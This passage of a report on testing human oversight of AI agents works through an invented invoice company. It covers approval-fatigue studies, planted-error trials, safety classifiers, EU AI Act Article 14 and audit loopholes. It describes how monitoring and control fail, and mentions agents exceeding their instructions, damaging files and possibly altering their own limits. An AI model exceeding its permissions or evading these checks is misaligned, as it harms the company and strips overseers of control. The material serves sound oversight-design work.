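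Companies that run agents have far more data on ordinary use than on planted errors. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more often. It also found that among the company's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

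Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%).

These figures are rough. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Claude also couldn't always tell real actions from tests. It looked at each action separately, so it could miss a series of reversible steps that together do permanent damage.

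The 97% approval rate for permission prompts was up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article on auto mode. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, but the rate alone can't confirm this. If 1% of commands are dangerous, a user who refuses all of those and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% overall. So does a user who approves every dangerous command and refuses 3% of the safe ones.

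Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented, compared with 3% of single commands. They evidently read plans more critically, but they may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach. The coding company Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through. To count those from usage data, a company would need to know which actions were harmful, and it knows this reliably only for the ones it planted.

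### Rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping up their skills in the underlying work. They base this on research into attention and automation, and don't report testing rotation on people who oversee AI agents.

In Anthropic's trial, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session. As a rough estimate, rotating overseers would more than triple the refusal rate late in a session, if fatigue explains the whole drop and a fresh overseer always performs like a tester at the start. Rotation may be worth having, but it can't fix this form of review, because even fresh overseers would let through about five out of six dangerous commands.

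### Planted tests in live use

The evidence for planting errors permanently is better. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. People got feedback on the correct answer for a third of the images and none for the rest. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images without feedback. When they also made up 20% of the images with feedback, people missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells. When Epping and colleagues raised the share to 50% in the images with feedback, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms.

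This is encouraging for the invoice company because it can easily plant errors, even though it can't make real ones more common. If it planted one an hour, checking each would take the overseer less than a minute, and the company would have 29 results in about four days.

Overseers probably have to keep encountering faults to stay alert to them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' trial, participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

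The company can use planted faults to train the overseer or to measure her performance, but it should use different faults for each. If she learns straight away that an order was planted, she will look harder at the next one. The company should give immediate feedback only on the training faults and wait until the trial is over to give feedback on the others.

### Fewer and better prompts

People switch off frequent prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, such as a request to run a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

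Fewer prompts alone may not make people more careful. A second group in Yan's study received 10 prompts instead of 18, because a model had approved eight harmless actions for them. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the group that saw every prompt. However, the simulated day was short, and cutting prompts could relieve more fatigue in users who face hundreds of them.

A third group wrote its own rules beforehand and blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Participants could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the hard decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about. Part of this group joined later and was not randomly assigned, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

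The evidence for better prompts is stronger. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped far more unsafe requests when the screen showed the steps that led to each one, but they rated the mental load at 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for the plain prompt. A company can use screens like this for only a small share of an agent's actions.

Software then has to block the commands that people miss. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a typical tester to the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

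The classifier may perform worse on subtler faults. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, although it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In the cases it missed, it often detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

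At the invoice company, software can compare account numbers and find duplicate invoices better than a tired person can. The overseer's time is better spent on the few orders where someone has to phone the supplier.

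## Writing the requirements and judging whether they are met

The invented invoice company can now put its requirements on one page. Most of the figures come from the earlier calculations on time, information, limits and overseers' performance. In the last column, "heavier load" means more agents or more alarms per overseer.

| Property | Measure | Threshold | Test | Evidence | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
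| Overseers stop wrong payments | Share of planted errors each overseer stops within 10 minutes, for the right reason | At least 90% | 61 errors on ordinary shifts, at most 2 missed | Bank's timestamps, overseer's stated reasons | New model, screen or overseer; heavier load |
| Overseers let correct payments through | Share of correct orders each overseer stops | Below 2% | 149 correct orders, none stopped | Payment system's log | New model, screen or overseer; heavier load |
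| An unanswered alarm loses no money | Seconds from a flagged order to its automatic cancellation | Under 600, at least 99% of the time | 299 unanswered alarms, none late | Bank's timestamps | New alert software or bank deadline |
| The stop command works | Seconds from the command to the agent losing all access | At most 15, at least 99% of the time | 299 stops, some in mid-task and some with sub-agents running, none slower | Log the agent can't edit | New tool or permissions |
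| Approval screens are true | Share of screens that differ from the records | Below 1% | 299 random screens, no mismatch | Saved screens, bank's and company's records | New model, tool or screen |
| Overseers know what is pending | Share of correct answers to each critical question | At least 80% | 22 unannounced freezes, at most 1 wrong answer per question | Answers, and the records at that moment | New screen or overseer; heavier load |
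| A cap limits losses to new accounts | Euros that all agents together send to accounts never paid before, in any 24 hours | €50,000 | Orders that exceed the cap by one euro, including two at once, all rejected | Payment system's log | New tool, permissions or payment software |
| Agents can't change their own limits | Successful attempts with an agent's login | None | Every known route, including a request to another agent | Log the agent can't edit | New tool or permissions |
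| Actions that nobody can undo wait for a person | Such actions carried out before approval | None | Tasks that call for each action on the list | Graded list of actions, approval log | New tool |
| The company finds errors its overseers missed | Time to discover a wrong action, then to tell the supplier | One day, then three days, at least 90% of the time | 29 harmless wrong actions hidden from the overseers, none late | Dates in the company's records | New model or new checking software |

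The bank sets the 10-minute limit. Nearly every other threshold is a decision about how much loss or delay the company will accept, so the finance director should sign it and give a reason. She also needs to see what the threshold costs. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, the five agents send 2.4 wrong orders a day. Overseers who stop exactly 90% of them let one through about every four days. At €2,000 each, the missed orders cost about €120,000 over 250 working days, before the company recovers anything.

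Some questions have no measure, so the page has to name the people who decide them.

| Question | Who judges | What a checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agents treat suppliers fairly? | A quarterly panel that includes someone who speaks for the suppliers | That the panel met, which payments it saw and what changed afterwards |
| Which actions can nobody undo? | Two people who grade the list separately; the head of payments settles differences | Both sets of answers |
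| Is the remaining loss acceptable? | The finance director | A signed figure that is older than the first trial |
| Should the company use the agents at all? | The board, advised by someone with no stake in the project | The decision and the reasons for it |

### When to test again

A pass holds only for the agents, staff and workload in the trial. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, say it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, and whether every system update or change of staff calls for one. The last column lists the changes that could alter each result and so call for a repeat. A new model may make different mistakes, which the overseers must also be able to catch. A new model doesn't affect the spending cap, because the payment system enforces the cap. A new tool might open a way around the cap, even if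 the overseers notice no difference.

The company has to know about a change to react to it. Its software supplier could replace the model overnight, so the contract should require notice, and the company should record the model's version every morning. Connecting the agent to another system is also a change. Boardman and McNeish recommend reassessing military AI systems when someone combines them into a larger system, because the combination can behave in ways that the parts did not. If the invoice agent starts taking delivery notes from a warehouse agent, each may pass its own tests and still let a wrong quantity through.

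At one planted error an hour, the 61-error trial takes nearly eight working days. If the supplier updated the model every month, the overseers would be tested on more than a third of their working days. While it waits for the results, the company can keep the old model or run the new one under a much lower cap.

Overseers also need retesting every six months or so, even if nothing has changed. Mitchell and colleagues draw on what Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A good result from the first month therefore becomes weaker evidence as the agents improve.

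Good overseers will sometimes fail by bad luck. One who stops 99% of errors passes the 61-error trial 98% of the time, but the chance that four such overseers all pass is only about 91%. After a failed trial, the company should change something, such as the overseer's training or workload, before testing her again with new errors, and it should keep the failed result on file. It shouldn't just repeat the trial, because an overseer who stops exactly 90% of errors has about a 5% chance of passing one trial and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

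### The requirements and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it probably doesn't bind the invoice company. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. To be high-risk, a system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, or be intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that pays suppliers doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, but one that screens job applicants would.

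The comparison is still useful because it shows what the company's page leaves out. The left column summarises the European Commission's *Article 14*.

| Article 14 | Closest requirement on the page | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| (1) People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Overseers stop wrong payments | Article 14 sets no share of errors they must stop |
| (2) Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | The panel on fairness | The page mostly protects the company's own money |
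| (3) Measures match the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | The signed thresholds | The page doesn't divide the work between the agent's maker and the company |
| (4a) Overseers understand what the system can and can't do, and can detect anomalies | Overseers know what is pending | Knowing today's orders is different from knowing what the agent does badly |
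| (4b) Overseers remain aware of automation bias | Overseers stop wrong payments | Article 14 requires awareness, not resistance |
| (4c) Overseers interpret the output correctly | True screens; overseers know what is pending | Article 14 sets no accuracy |
| (4d) Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Overseers stop wrong payments | The page doesn't test whether the company could manage without the agents |
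| (4e) Overseers can interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state | The stop command works | Article 14 sets no time; the page tests that access ends, not that the halted task is safe |
| (5) Two competent people confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions | None | Not relevant to invoices |

The company should fix four of these gaps. It can ask overseers to predict how the agents will handle unusual invoices, switch the agents off for a day to see whether staff can cope, and check what work is left half-finished each time someone stops an agent. It should also name the responsible firm next to each requirement.

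Article 14 shares a weakness with the Geneva report and the FDA's rule on clinical software. The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things, but meeting that requirement doesn't establish that they do them. The clearest example is awareness of automation bias. A poster above the overseer's desk would make her aware of the bias, but the only way to find out whether she resists it is to plant errors in the system's output and see if she catches them.

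Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has had training. In an empirical trial, the overseer would monitor the system for a set time and be scored on how many bad outputs she catches. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. Trials are expensive and need specialists, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues suggest, among other things, adding a trial when the checklist result is unclear. However, nominal control can clearly pass a checklist, so it would be better to require a trial whenever a missed error could do serious harm.

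### Dates and the missing standard

High-risk systems don't have to comply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it moved the compliance date for stand-alone systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

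The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, cites the lack of standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced their first finished standard for the Act, which covers quality management, not human oversight.

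The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). VDE, a German engineering association, lists human oversight under part 1 of the same series, but the draft is now a separate part 3.

DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which matches much of the invoice company's page. It lists clauses on reaction time, overload, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overriding and reversing outputs, and reaching a safe state. It also distinguishes between reviewing results afterwards, responding to alerts, and continuous monitoring. The most promising heading is "Testing for automation bias". Article 14 requires only awareness of this bias, so the clause would go further if its final version sets a method and a pass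 mark.

The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. A firm that only buys an agent would still have to test its own overseers. The first edition may also contain known faults. To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft can skip the formal vote if the result of the public enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry would then not be addressed until the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

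### What the White House accord's auditors would check

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

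Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but a signed contract is enough to pass. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also write the internal standards they are audited against, so a company could pass by meeting a weak standard.

These auditors would examine the companies that make the models. Even a thorough audit of OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't show whether an overseer at the invoice company notices a forged account number. The invoice company could reasonably ask its supplier for the audit report, but it would still have to run its own trials or pay someone to run them.

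It is also unclear who will check the auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm calls this a loophole in the accord. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the warning is plausible because the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Planting a fault in the records would help here too. If the auditor doesn't report it, the audit is worth little.

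### How a system passes while control is nominal

The easiest way to pass is to set the threshold at whatever the product already achieves. Suppose the first trial shows that overseers stop 72% of wrong payments, and a week later someone lowers the requirement from 90% to 70%. The expected loss at the threshold triples to €360,000 a year. A checker can spot this from old versions of the page, which show that the threshold changed after the first results. The reason given for the new threshold is also usually about what is achievable, not about losses. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, a company could justify any form of oversight as the "best possible" option.

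A company can also get a better result by testing its staff when they are fresh and expect the planted errors. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a long session, so a trial that covered only the start would have made them look more than three times as vigilant. The checker should compare the times of the planted errors with the staff roster, and how the overseers behaved during the trial with how they behaved in other weeks. If an overseer spends 180 seconds on each alarm during the trial and 40 seconds the week after, the trial is weak evidence of how she normally works.

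Other overseers see the errors but aren't allowed to stop anything in practice. In the logs, every stop may follow a call to a manager, a manager may restart the agent a minute after each stop, or there may be no stops at all. The agents send 2.4 wrong orders a day. If the software flags 80% of them and the overseer stops 90% of those, a month of 21 working days should contain about 36 correct stops, so a month with none needs an explanation. The checker can also ask the overseer to halt all five agents at the busiest time of day, without telling her manager, and see whether anyone overrules or reprimands her. If her bonus depends on the number of payments processed, she has a reason not to use the authority she has on paper.

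Sometimes the overseer's main function is to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and in a similar way a person with little control absorbs the blame and protects the system and the firms behind it. Boardman and McNeish connect the term with nominal control, because people who can't influence a system can't be responsible for what it does.

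The writer of an incident report can mistake a design fault for an overseer's error. When three alarms arrive together, the invoice overseer gets to the third too late for the bank's deadline. If the automatic cancellation also failed, the writer might conclude that she "failed to cancel the payment", although she never had the chance. The company should therefore calculate how much time she had before it records an overseer's error. If she had too little, the cause is the workload or the software. A checker can also count how many of a year's reports ended with retraining the overseer and how many ended with changes to the screen, the staffing or the agent. If nearly all of them ended with retraining, the company is probably treating design faults as personal ones.

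### Does requiring oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. He looked at policies that require it and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor pass responsibility to front-line staff.

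In the trials of people who supervise agents, no group came close to stopping 90% of errors, which supports the first part of his argument. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can at each decision.

Green proposes institutional review before deployment. The agency must justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public gets a say. The invoice company's page can supply the evidence, but this meets the objection only if the company fixed the consequences of a failed test in advance. A sensible rule would let the company reduce what the agents can do after a failure, but not lower the threshold.

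If overseers stop only 60% of the errors made by agents that handle invoices, the company can restrict the agents to known suppliers and small amounts, and accept the remaining loss. It should then tell its auditors that these limits are the main safeguard and that the overseers are an extra one. Limits like these can't make up for weak oversight of an agent that decides who loses their housing benefit, because a cap of ten wrongful evictions a month would be indefensible. If overseers can't catch that agent's errors, the agency should not use it for these decisions.

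Refusing the agent also has drawbacks, since the people who would do the work without it make mistakes too. The fairest comparison is to give the same planted errors to staff working without the agent. If they catch 70% of the errors and overseers with the agent catch 80%, the agent may be worth using for the sake of accuracy. But that result doesn't show that a person controls the agent, and the company shouldn't claim that it does.

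Institutional review can also become a formality. A board that has approved its last 30 proposals may have seen 30 good ones, or it may approve everything. A checker could find out by submitting a proposal with trial results well below the threshold and seeing whether the board rejects it.
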